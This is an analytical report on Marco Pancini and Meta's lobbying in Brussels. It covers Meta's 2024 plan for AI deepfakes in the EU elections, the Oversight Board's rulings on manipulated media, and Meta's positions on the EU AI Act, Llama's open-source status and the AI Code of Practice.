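# Marco Pancini and Meta's positions on European AI rules and election deepfakes

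## Who is Marco Pancini, and what does a head of EU affairs do?

Marco Pancini studied law and has worked on public policy for Google and then for Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. He was Meta's head of EU affairs in early 2024, when the European Union was finishing its law on artificial intelligence and preparing for the European Parliament elections that June. His public statements present Meta's case to the lawmakers who regulate it, so they are good evidence of what the company wanted those lawmakers to accept but weak evidence of what Pancini privately thinks. The figures in them are Meta's own.

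### Career before Meta

All of Pancini's known employers are internet companies whose users supply the goods or the content. After university he joined the start-up team at iBazar, an early European online auction site, according to his speaker profile for the United Nations' 2014 Internet Governance Forum. He moved to eBay when it bought iBazar in 2001, and held a head-level post there from 2002 to 2007. By early 2010 he was policy counsel at Google Italy. By August 2021 he was director of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at YouTube, which Google owns.

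While at Google, Pancini twice took a public position on how responsible platforms are for what their users post, and the two positions differ considerably.

The first came out of a criminal case. In September 2006 schoolchildren in Turin uploaded a film of a disabled boy being bullied to Google Video, then the company's video site. It stayed online for about two months. Global Voices reported that a user first alerted Google staff on the afternoon of 6 November, and that Google removed the film about 24 hours later, two hours after a formal complaint from the police. The boy's father and Vivi Down, an association for people with Down syndrome, pressed for a prosecution. In early 2010 an Italian court threw out the defamation charge but convicted three Google executives of handling personal data illegally, and gave each a six-month suspended sentence.

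Speaking for Google, Pancini protested that "our executives had nothing to do with that video" and accused the judges of calling into question the principles on which the internet rests. The principle at stake was the difference between a publisher, which is responsible for everything it prints, and a host, which only stores other people's material. Under the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, so long as it acts promptly once it does know. Global Voices, writing before the court gave its written reasons, thought the verdict treated Google as a publisher, since Google would have needed permission before distributing the boy's data and would have been liable before anyone complained. Prosecutors complained more narrowly that Google had waited for the police before acting, which Pancini's quoted remarks do not address. A Milan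 appeals court acquitted the executives in December 2012.

The EU changed the law with its 2019 Copyright Directive. Article 17 makes services like YouTube directly liable when users upload protected works without permission. To avoid liability, a service has to show that it made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. In *YouTube’s approach to copyright* (2021), a post dated 31 August, Pancini wrote that YouTube supported updating copyright rules. He did not argue against Article 17, and spent most of the post describing the tools YouTube already had.

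The main system was Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files from rightsholders and lets them block a match or take the advertising money from it. Pancini said YouTube had invested more than $100 million in it, and that in over 95% of claims the rightsholder left the video up and took the money. YouTube had paid media companies, creators and artists $30 billion in three years, and had paid the music industry more than $4 billion in the previous twelve months, 30% of it from users' uploads. Pancini also announced that any rightsholder who had made one successful removal request could now use a second system, the Copyright Match Tool, even without a YouTube channel.

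In 2010 Pancini defended a platform that had to act only once it knew of a problem, and in 2021 he presented one that checks uploads as they arrive and pays the copyright owners. A company can hold both positions without contradiction, since the first case concerned criminal liability for a privacy violation and the second concerned civil liability for copyright. But Pancini had moved from resisting a duty to offering the company's own system as the way to meet it. His 2021 figures also don't address the most common complaint from critics of Article 17, that automatic matching blocks lawful quotation and parody. He mentioned users' rights in only part of one sentence and gave no number for mistaken claims.

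### The move to Meta

Aura Salla, a Finnish former adviser at the European Commission, was Meta's head of EU affairs before Pancini. She held the post from May 2020 to April 2023, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, an open letter from watchdog groups. The earliest record of Pancini at Meta is a European Parliament access pass that began on 29 September 2023, listed in LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a copy of the company's entry in the EU lobby register. He signed *How Meta Is Preparing for the EU’s 2024 Parliament Elections* as head of EU affairs in February 2024. His exact starting date is not public, and someone else may have held the post between him and Salla.

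The last dated evidence of Pancini working for Meta is his appearance before the Parliament's internal market committee on 16 October 2025. EUobserver called him "Meta's EU lobbyist" but did not give his title. It is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026.

That hearing was also typical of the work. An EU law on the transparency and targeting of political advertising had taken effect six days earlier, and Meta had responded by ending all political, electoral and social-issue ads in the EU. Pancini said it did so because the law limited the use of personal data for targeting, required users' specific consent, and left unclear what counted as "political". He told the committee that Meta could either sell "an ineffective product" or withdraw. Some members agreed that the guidelines were unclear and the consent rules confusing, but did not accept that this justified a total withdrawal.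 Sandro Gozi, the Italian liberal who had led the Parliament's work on the law, accused Meta of "an allergy to EU legislation" and said the rules were simply not in its interest. A Commission official called the withdrawal a commercial choice that the law did not require.

### Meta's lobbying operation

The think tank Bruegel, in its speaker page *Aura Salla*, says the head of EU affairs oversees the company's work on EU policy with the European institutions and member states. The watchdogs wrote in their letter that Salla was also responsible for the whole lobbying team. Pancini has a deputy, Marisa Jimenez, who also came from Google and joined Meta in February 2018, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*.

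In its register entry as of May 2024, Meta declared EU lobbying costs of between €9 million and €10 million for 2023. It also declared 41 lobbyists, equivalent to 18.45 full-time jobs, because only ten lobbied full time and 24 spent a quarter of their hours or less on it. Those staff numbers are for 2022, before Pancini's first appearance, and exclude anyone who spent 5% or less of their time on lobbying. Seven people, including Pancini, held passes to the Parliament. Meta also paid fourteen outside firms, with the largest amount, €400,000 to €499,999, going to Trilligent. It belonged to or sponsored dozens of associations and think tanks, including the employers' federation BusinessEurope and Bruegel.

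The list of files Meta was following has about fifty entries. The AI Act comes first, and later entries include crypto-assets, batteries, child sexual abuse material, minimum corporate tax and the allocation of the 6 GHz radio band. A head of EU affairs with that list is a generalist who handles AI as one subject among many.

Meta met Commission officials about AI several times in 2023. In June it discussed AI with the staff of two commissioners, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, and then with Breton in person in San Francisco. On 30 November it met an adviser to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen "on AI". A meeting on the AI Act itself followed on 1 December, a week before negotiators reached a political deal on the law. At Davos in January 2024, Meta discussed disinformation, AI, the DSA and the coming elections with Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová. These are about five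 of the 222 high-level Commission meetings that LobbyFacts counts for Meta since November 2014. The entries name the officials but rarely anyone from Meta, so they don't show which meetings Pancini attended. They also leave out all meetings with lower-ranking Commission staff.

Meta's lobbying spending has since edged up. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* describes a study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory which found that Meta spends €10 million a year, the most of any technology company, out of €151 million for the sector. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but their figures are the low ends of ranges the companies themselves declared. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), citing the same groups, reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025 and that Meta had more meetings with members of the Parliament than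 any other technology company.

Many people who do this work come from government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2022) found that 71% of Meta's current and former Parliament-accredited lobbyists had worked for an EU or national public body, though it counted stays as short as two months, including internships. Salla moved from government to Meta and back. She won a seat in the Parliament in 2024, and in 2026 her political group made her its lead negotiator on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several EU digital laws. The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules* quotes one colleague who called the appointment unacceptable and another who thought former lobbyists might make good regulators. Pancini is not known to have held a government post.

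### The three laws behind the AI dispute

Three of the files on Meta's list govern most of what the company does with AI in Europe.

The **AI Act**, adopted in 2024, regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It bans a few uses and puts requirements on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It adds separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which developers can build into many products. Meta's Llama models are an example.

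The **Digital Services Act (DSA)** kept the rule that Google had relied on in Italy, that a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. It also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including harm to elections. The Commission enforces this requirement. *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risks from scam ads, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures.

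The **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)**, which has applied since 2018, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one basis. Another, "legitimate interests", allows a company to use the data without consent if its interest is lawful, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh that interest.

Meta argues its case to those who enforce these laws as well as those who write them. In April 2026 it asked for a meeting with Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) list data protection, AI regulation and a presentation of Meta's "AI for Compliance" work as subjects. They identify Meta by its register number and don't name any of its representatives.

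### Who speaks for Meta

Several people outrank the head of EU affairs. One is Markus Reinisch, vice-president for public policy in Europe, who gave the opening remarks at Meta's Brussels AI symposium (TechDefused, *Meta urges Europe to scale artificial intelligence leadership*). Above him is the head of global affairs. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, ran all Meta's policy work from 2022. In January 2025 he announced that he would step down in favour of his deputy, Joel Kaplan (Kroet, 2025, *Nick Clegg to step down as Meta's global affairs chief*). Kaplan had been at Meta since 2011 and, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*, had earlier been deputy chief of staff for policy in George W. Bush's White House.

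Meta's tone changed after Kaplan became policy chief. *Zuckerberg's new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how, six weeks later at the Munich Security Conference, he warned the Commission that he would turn to President Donald Trump if Brussels treated Meta unfairly. Pancini's posts contain no such warning. In February 2024, he had said that the DSA partly guided Meta's preparations for the elections.

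That election post is the only known statement on AI that Pancini signed at Meta. His October 2025 remarks to the Parliament were spoken and concerned political advertising. Pancini's job was to argue Meta's case in Brussels, but the company's objections to the AI Act and its defence of training AI on users' posts came from other executives, spokespeople and company documents, so they should not be attributed to him.

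## What did Pancini promise about AI-generated content in the 2024 European elections, and what happened?

On 25 February 2024, a little over three months before the European Parliament elections, Pancini published Meta's plan for dealing with misinformation, foreign influence campaigns and AI-generated content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta promised only to hold AI-generated content to the same rules as other content and to label some of what those rules allowed. AI fakes were rare in the June vote, according to both Meta's count and an outside one, but the plan was weakest against faked audio. Meta has since stopped selling political ads in the EU and begun to move away from fact-checkers elsewhere.

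### The plan, step by step

Pancini described several treatments, from removal down to a label:

1. Meta removes content that could contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, or that aims to stop people from voting. It makes no difference whether AI produced it.
2. Independent fact-checkers can review what stays up. One of their ratings, "Altered", covers faked or manipulated audio, video and photos. Meta puts a warning label on a post with that rating and shows it to fewer people.
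3. Photorealistic AI content that breaks no rule stays up with an AI label, a notice that AI made or altered it. If the content carries a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on something important, Meta "may add a more prominent label".
4. Advertisers on social issues, elections or politics have to disclose, "in certain cases", that they digitally created or altered a realistic image, video or recording. They must also prove who they are and that they live in the EU, and say who paid. Meta rejects ads that fact-checkers have debunked, and ads that discourage voting, claim victory early or question the election's legitimacy.

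The words "may" and "in certain cases" left a lot to Meta's discretion. Pancini set no time limit for a fact-check or a label, so it would be hard to show afterwards that Meta had missed a target. As in his 2021 post on copyright, he responded to a legal duty mainly by describing systems the company already had.

He also announced an Elections Operations Center for the EU, where staff from Meta's intelligence, engineering, legal and other teams would look for threats and respond in real time. Digital Watch's *Meta takes action against disinformation and AI misuse ahead of EU elections* calls Pancini the centre's leader, but his post named nobody as its head. The mistake probably arose because he signed the post.

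Meta had also just signed an industry accord on election deepfakes, which Pancini cited as part of the company's approach. Twenty technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and TikTok, announced the accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. They promised to develop ways to detect and trace deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, and to act on it when they found it on their services. The accord was voluntary and did not require them to remove deepfakes.

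### What Pancini's figures measure

Pancini's main figures describe Meta's moderation before the campaign, and none of them is about AI.

Meta had 26 fact-checking partners in the EU, working in 22 languages, and was adding three in Bulgaria, France and Slovakia. The EU has 24 official languages, so at least two had no partner. Meta's own 15,000 content reviewers covered all 24, but they enforce Meta's rules, which allow some false posts. The number of partners also doesn't indicate how many posts they could check in the last days of a campaign.

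Between July and December 2023, more than 68 million pieces of content that people viewed in the EU on Facebook and Instagram had fact-checking labels. Without an estimate of all the false posts people saw, this figure does not show what share the system caught. Pancini added that 95% of people do not click through to a labelled post, but this leaves out everyone who saw the post before it was labelled.

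In the same six months, Meta removed 430,000 ads across the EU because they lacked a disclaimer. An ad without a disclaimer may be truthful, so this figure doesn't show how many ads were deceptive. It also leaves out the ads Meta missed, and there may have been many. *No Embargo in Sight*, an April 2024 report by the research group AI Forensics, estimated that Meta caught fewer than 5% of the political ads that advertisers had not declared.

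### Why Meta treated images differently from audio and video

Meta planned to label AI-generated images automatically by reading provenance signals, which are metadata or invisible watermarks that an image generator puts into each file it makes. A platform can check uploads for these signals if it knows their format. Meta already labelled photorealistic images from its own generator, and Pancini said the company was building tools to do the same for images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock.

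For video and audio, Meta relied on users to disclose that AI had made a clip. It would add a feature for doing so, and might penalise those who did not. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, had explained earlier that month that other companies had begun to put signals into their image generators, but not into audio and video tools on the same scale, so Meta had no signals to detect.

Both methods work best on people who mean no harm. Someone can strip the metadata from an image or use a generator that adds none. Disclosure is weaker still, because a person who fakes a recording to damage a candidate has no reason to admit it, and Meta can only penalise them for not disclosing it once it has discovered that the recording is fake.

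### A fake recording two days before the vote

Suppose that two days before an election, someone posts a fabricated recording of a candidate talking about buying votes.

The recording doesn't incite violence or tell anyone to stay at home, so Meta has no ground to remove it under its first step, though it might if the fake voice had given a false polling date. The post also gets no AI label, because the recording has no signal for Meta to read and the uploader discloses nothing. Meta had promised to use keyword detection to group election posts for fact-checkers, which helps if the caption contains the right words. The fact-checkers then have to establish that the recording is fake, and Meta labels it and shows it to fewer people only after they rate it "Altered". Meta's staff could add the more prominent label themselves, but they would also need some reason to think the recording was fake.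 The advertising rules apply only if someone pays to promote the post.

So the outcome depends mostly on how many people hear the recording before the fact-checkers finish.

Something nearly identical had happened in Slovakia in September 2023. Two days before the parliamentary election, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Both quickly denied it, but the clip spread during the legal silence period before the vote, when Slovak media may not discuss election news. According to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Robert Barca of AFP, the news agency that checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, concluded that more than 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. It also spread by chain email, which Meta could not stop. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who opposed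 military aid to Ukraine.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that some commentators went too far in calling Slovakia's election the first swung by a deepfake. They write that Šimečka's lead in the exit polls was probably an illusion, because many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not answer them. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation. They still take the clip seriously, because prominent politicians shared it and it appears to have circulated widely on Telegram, where its reach is hard to measure. Nobody can show that the clip changed the result, but it reached a large audience when it was hardest to correct.

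### The Oversight Board and the April 2024 change

Meta had a separate rule against manipulated media in 2023, but it did not apply to the Slovak clip, which was audio. A press report in the AI Incident Database noted at the time that the rule covered only video.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, criticised this rule earlier in the month of Pancini's post. The case concerned a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden placing a sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest at her request. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately. The rule covered only AI-made content that showed people saying things they had not said. Meta left the clip up, and the Board agreed that the rule did not apply, because the clip was made without AI and misrepresented Biden's actions rather than his words.

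The Board called the rule "incoherent". It saw no sense in treating a deepfake differently from a fake that anyone could make with a phone's editing tools, and wanted Meta to cover audio, faked actions and every method of alteration. It also wanted Meta to label a fake and every identical copy, instead of removing them, if the fake broke no other rule.

Meta accepted most of this in April 2024. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed the decision to label a wider range of video, audio and images as "made with AI". The labels began in May, and in July Meta was to stop removing videos solely because they were manipulated. When Europeans voted in June, the new labels were in place and the old removal rule still applied.

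The new policy nominally covered audio, but the label still depended on an image signal or on the uploader's honesty. In October 2024, for example, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election in Iraqi Kurdistan, a party-affiliated media outlet with about four million followers posted a recording of two rival politicians apparently planning to rig the vote. Two users reported the post, and Meta closed the reports without review. Meta later labelled some copies of the recording but not the reported post, which drew about 200,000 views.

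In its June 2025 decision on the case, *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, the Oversight Board reported that Meta could automatically identify and label only static images. Meta also had no Kurdish-language fact-checkers available during the election. The Board called the failure to label every copy "incoherent and unjustifiable", since Meta had agreed to do so after the Biden case.

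Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) explains that the company had labelled only some posts to avoid false positives. Staff would now also apply a high-risk label to identical copies, except where a user shared the clip to condemn or debunk it. That fixes the copying problem, but someone still has to spot the first copy. Meta had more fact-checkers in Europe than in Kurdistan, but the limits on detecting audio were the same everywhere.

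### AI content in the June 2024 vote

Six months after the European elections, Meta published its own account, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*. In it, Clegg (2024) wrote that fears about generative AI "did not materialize in a significant way" and that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation.

The figure combines major elections in eleven places, including the United States, India and the EU, and Clegg did not give a separate one for Europe. It is also a share of what fact-checkers rated, and it does not count fakes that nobody recognised as AI or that no partner had time to check. Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests in the month before election day for pictures of leading politicians, all of them American.

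An outside count supports this. Sam Stockwell, a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found only 11 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the European Parliament and French elections combined. This count is also a minimum, because viral cases are the easiest to find. But journalists and rival parties would have had strong reason to publicise any convincing fakes that reached a large share of voters, and I know of no such case from the European vote.

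Clegg also concluded that Meta's policies "proved sufficient", but the evidence for that is weaker. A low volume of fakes could mean that Meta's measures worked or that few people tried to post them, and neither count can distinguish between these explanations.

Meta's system for labelling images did operate on a large scale. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. On Facebook, users clicked on a label or otherwise interacted with it about once in every 15,000 views. These are worldwide totals from after the European vote, and they include harmless pictures as well as deceptive ones, so they show little about whether the labels helped voters recognise fakes.

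### CrowdTangle and the Commission's case

Outsiders could have checked Meta's claims more easily with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let researchers and journalists follow public posts in real time. Meta had decided to close it and replace it with the Meta Content Library, which Pancini recommended to fact-checkers for its "powerful search capability".

On 30 April 2024, five weeks before the vote, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the DSA. Its announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*, lists the closure of CrowdTangle "without an adequate replacement" among the suspected breaches. The others concerned deceptive advertising, Meta's handling of political content, researchers' access to data, and how users could report illegal posts or appeal Meta's decisions. The Commission had already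 questioned Meta about generative AI, but AI labels were not among the suspected breaches.

Meta responded at the end of May with 27 public CrowdTangle dashboards, one for each member state (Eunews, 2024). AlgorithmWatch's *Meta’s elections dashboard* called them a disappointing sign. The group explained that a monitoring dashboard can search for keywords, but narrow terms miss relevant posts and a broad one like "vote" returns posts about game shows. Some irrelevant posts are normal, but they should not dominate the feed.

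Meta shut down CrowdTangle on 14 August. It said that CrowdTangle had shown only part of the public content on its platforms and that the new library was more complete. But researchers thought the library offered nowhere near the same functionality, according to Fortune's *Meta pulled its disinformation tracker from Facebook* (2024). The Commission gave Meta until 6 September to explain its plans for data access and election monitoring.

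More than two years later, the Commission has still not made a final decision. On 30 November 2026 it closed the parts of the case about reporting illegal content and appealing against Meta's decisions, after Meta made binding commitments to simplify both. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission is still investigating disinformation, misleading ads, the visibility of political content and the missing election-monitoring tool. A Commission spokesperson said those parts had produced no agreement because platforms had not offered strong enough commitments.

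The preliminary finding on scam ads came three days later, from the same proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and one remedy would be to verify advertisers. Pancini had promised in 2024 to verify political advertisers, but that would not cover scammers selling investments, because they do not declare their ads as political. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

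### What is left of the plan

The advertising rules have largely lost their purpose in the EU. Meta stopped taking political, electoral and social-issue ads there in October 2025, so advertisers can no longer lawfully buy the kind of ad that required an AI disclosure. Politicians can still post without paying, and those posts remain subject to fact-checks and AI labels. Undeclared political ads are now forbidden, but the ban helps only to the extent that Meta can find them.

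Meta's fact-checking is less secure than it was in 2024. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use Community Notes, which volunteers write, instead. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta kept its European partners. But in September 2026 it began testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, and Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company suggested its work with fact-checkers there could end. Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The Oversight Board replied that notes are not a sufficient substitute and asked Meta to keep both.

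The early numbers support the Board's caution. After a year and a half in the United States, Meta reported 1.4 million contributors and just over 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 notes per contributor. On X, which runs a similar system, only about a tenth of the notes people write appear. Relying on notes would seriously weaken the response to the fake recording two days before a vote, because supporters of the two candidates would have to agree on a note within hours. Even then, Meta would not demote the post, because notes, unlike fact-checks, do not carry that penalty.

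Meta's voluntary measures have shrunk, but the law now requires some of what Pancini offered. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generators of synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. For generators already on the market by that date, companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire.

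The marking duty could close the gap that Clegg described in 2024, since compliant audio and video tools will now produce signals that Meta can detect. The AI Act requires Meta to mark what its own generators make, but it does not require platforms to label what their users upload. Any duty to do so comes from the DSA, which lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures a very large platform may have to take against the risks it finds. A private individual who clones a candidate's voice using a downloaded model that adds no watermark falls outside the disclosure duty, and Meta has no signal to detect.

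## What has Meta argued about the EU AI Act?

Since 2023 Meta has argued that the EU should regulate what people do with AI rather than the underlying models. In 2023 it proposed edits to the AI Act, which it expected to operate under, but by October 2025 it wanted the EU to pause the Act and delete its rules on general-purpose models.

Pancini does not discuss the AI Act in any known interview, panel, letter or released lobbying document. Meta's main position paper on the law dates from September 2023, and the first record of him at Meta is from the end of that month, so he may have had no part in writing it. He probably argued for the company's position in private.

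### What Meta asked for in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the debate. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to treat any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. In June the Parliament adopted milder rules that would require developers of "foundation models" (the term then used for general-purpose models) to identify foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

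Meta published its position paper while negotiators were working on that text. Its main principle was to regulate uses rather than the technology. The same language model can help a student revise or help an employer reject job applicants, and only the second puts someone's livelihood at stake. On this view, the risk comes from the use, so the duties should fall on whoever chose it. Microsoft and OpenAI made the same argument to the Commission.

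Corporate Europe Observatory replied that this lets the developers "off the hook" and passes the cost to the companies that build products on their models. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on Llama didn't choose the training data and can't inspect it, so it would struggle to find a bias that Meta introduced. Any flaw in the model may also carry over to every other product built on it.

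Meta also wanted to keep the Act's risk-based structure, which places few duties on most AI, and to avoid duplicating other laws. It therefore objected to classing AI that influences elections as high-risk, since the DSA already required large platforms to address election risks. It said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and it opposed a duty to report the environmental impact of foundation models.

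Open source mattered more to Meta than to most of its rivals, because Meta lets people download its Llama models. Once thousands of people have copied a model, Meta can't withdraw or change those copies, as OpenAI can with a model that runs on its own servers. Any duty that assumes continuing control is therefore harder for Meta to meet. But this also gives regulators a reason to act early, since the developer can't fix the copies after release.

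Meta still wanted to improve the AI Act when it sent member states a 134-page document proposing specific changes. The document followed the layout of the negotiators' own table, with columns for the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the member states. Meta replaced the column for the draft agreement with one headed "Meta's suggestion", where it reworded dozens of articles and justified each change. Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out that rights groups lacked the resources for work on this scale.

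### What the final Act gave Meta

| Meta's request in 2023 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | Regulates both, with a separate chapter for general-purpose models |
| Keep the risk-based structure | Keeps it, and adds a "systemic risk" category for the most capable models |
| Don't class AI that influences elections as high-risk | Classes it as high-risk |
| Leave copyright to copyright law | Requires developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content |
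| No reporting of environmental impact | Requires developers to record a model's energy use in documentation for the regulator, but not to publish it |
| Protect open-source development | Exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

Meta lost on its main principle but partly got its way on several others. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on rules for foundation models, although these were much lighter than Benifei and Tudorache's first idea. Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded prematurely the month before that the industry had largely prevented the needed rules.

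The election category is narrow. The European Commission's *Recital 62* limits it to systems "intended to be used to influence" a vote and leaves out tools that only help organise a campaign. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission's guidelines also exclude general recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in a feed, although the Commission accepts that these systems can affect political opinions. MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* reports that negotiators had earlier rejected an amendment that would have made large platforms' recommender systems high-risk, but adds that these systems might come back into scope by another route. Facebook and Instagram depend on recommender systems, so the exclusion may be worth more to Meta than anything in the table, though nobody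 has shown that Meta's lobbying caused it.

Meta has claimed some influence over the law. Meta's *Open Loop EU AI Act program*, a page about a scheme in which companies try out draft rules, says that the final Act adopted many of the scheme's key recommendations, including clearer definitions, duties that vary with risk, and "sandboxes" where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. This is weak evidence of influence, since the Commission had proposed sandboxes in 2021 and many others wanted clearer definitions. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's later view that the Act is fundamentally unsound.

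### Why the largest Llama model gets no exemption

In late 2023 the presidency of the Council of the EU asked member states whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that do not pose a systemic risk. Under the final Act, developers of such models do not have to write technical documentation for the regulator or for companies that build on the models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

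Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that a model with systemic risk loses the exemption entirely. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trained on). The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model.

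In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gives about 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest model. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about a third below the threshold. Meta released models of both sizes in the same family, and the Act treats them quite differently.

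For the larger model, Meta does have to write the documentation. It also has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Meta can argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to convince the Commission. It has until August 2027 to meet these duties for the 405-billion-parameter model, because that model was released before August 2025.

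### Is Llama open source?

For the smaller models, the exemption depends on whether Llama is open source. Anyone can download the trained parameters, but Meta's licence forbids certain uses. A company also needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a licence to let anyone use the program for any purpose.

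In May 2025, a group of MEPs led by Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues (2025) asked the Commission to make clear that models under licences like Llama's "cannot be considered Open Source for the purposes of the AI Act". They warned that a looser reading would undermine the law, endanger citizens' rights and harm European competitiveness. Benifei, who also signed, had led the Parliament's work on the Act and so had good reason to know what the open-source exemption was for, though his signature doesn't bind the Commission or a court.

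Meta has answered similar criticism by saying that no single definition of open-source AI exists. The MEPs partly conceded this by also asking the Commission to follow international efforts to write one. But the Commission could interpret its own law without a universal definition. In guidelines published in July 2025, it said that a licence does not qualify if it restricts use once a company passes a certain number of users, as Llama's does. Under the Commission's interpretation, even the small Llama models get no exemption, though only the EU's courts can settle the question.

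Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, discusses a theory that Meta insists on calling Llama open source because the Act has special rules for open-source models and doesn't refer to the Open Source Initiative's definition. Meta does have this incentive for its smaller models, but it can't explain why Meta also uses the label for a model that is too large to benefit. The term also had obvious marketing value regardless of the Act.

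### From staying out of the Pact to refusing the Code

In September 2024 Meta's tone was still mild. The Commission had invited companies to join the AI Pact, a voluntary promise to follow key parts of the Act before they became binding. Meta, Apple and X did not sign, according to Bustamante's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact* (2024). But Meta said it welcomed harmonised EU rules, PYMNTS reported, and was concentrating on complying with the Act itself. The Express Tribune's *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI pact* (2024) presented this as a delay, and Meta had left open the possibility of joining later.

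Kaplan replaced Clegg as policy chief a few months later. In February 2025 he attacked the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which would show developers one way to comply with the Act. At a Meta event that month, he also called on the EU to change what Meta's *Joel Kaplan on EU Regulation and Innovation* (2025) calls its "overbearing approach" to technology.

The Commission published the finished Code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On copyright, signatories promise not to bypass rightsholders' technical barriers to scraping or collect material from piracy sites, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, in a post quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling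 It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that it would hold back European companies wanting to build on the most advanced models.

Kaplan's post didn't say which measures went too far, so the objection is difficult to test. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would sign, which suggests that a leading developer could accept the Code, though neither company gives away its best models as Meta did. Campaigners thought the Code didn't go far enough. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers a report which found that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had lobbied to weaken the text.

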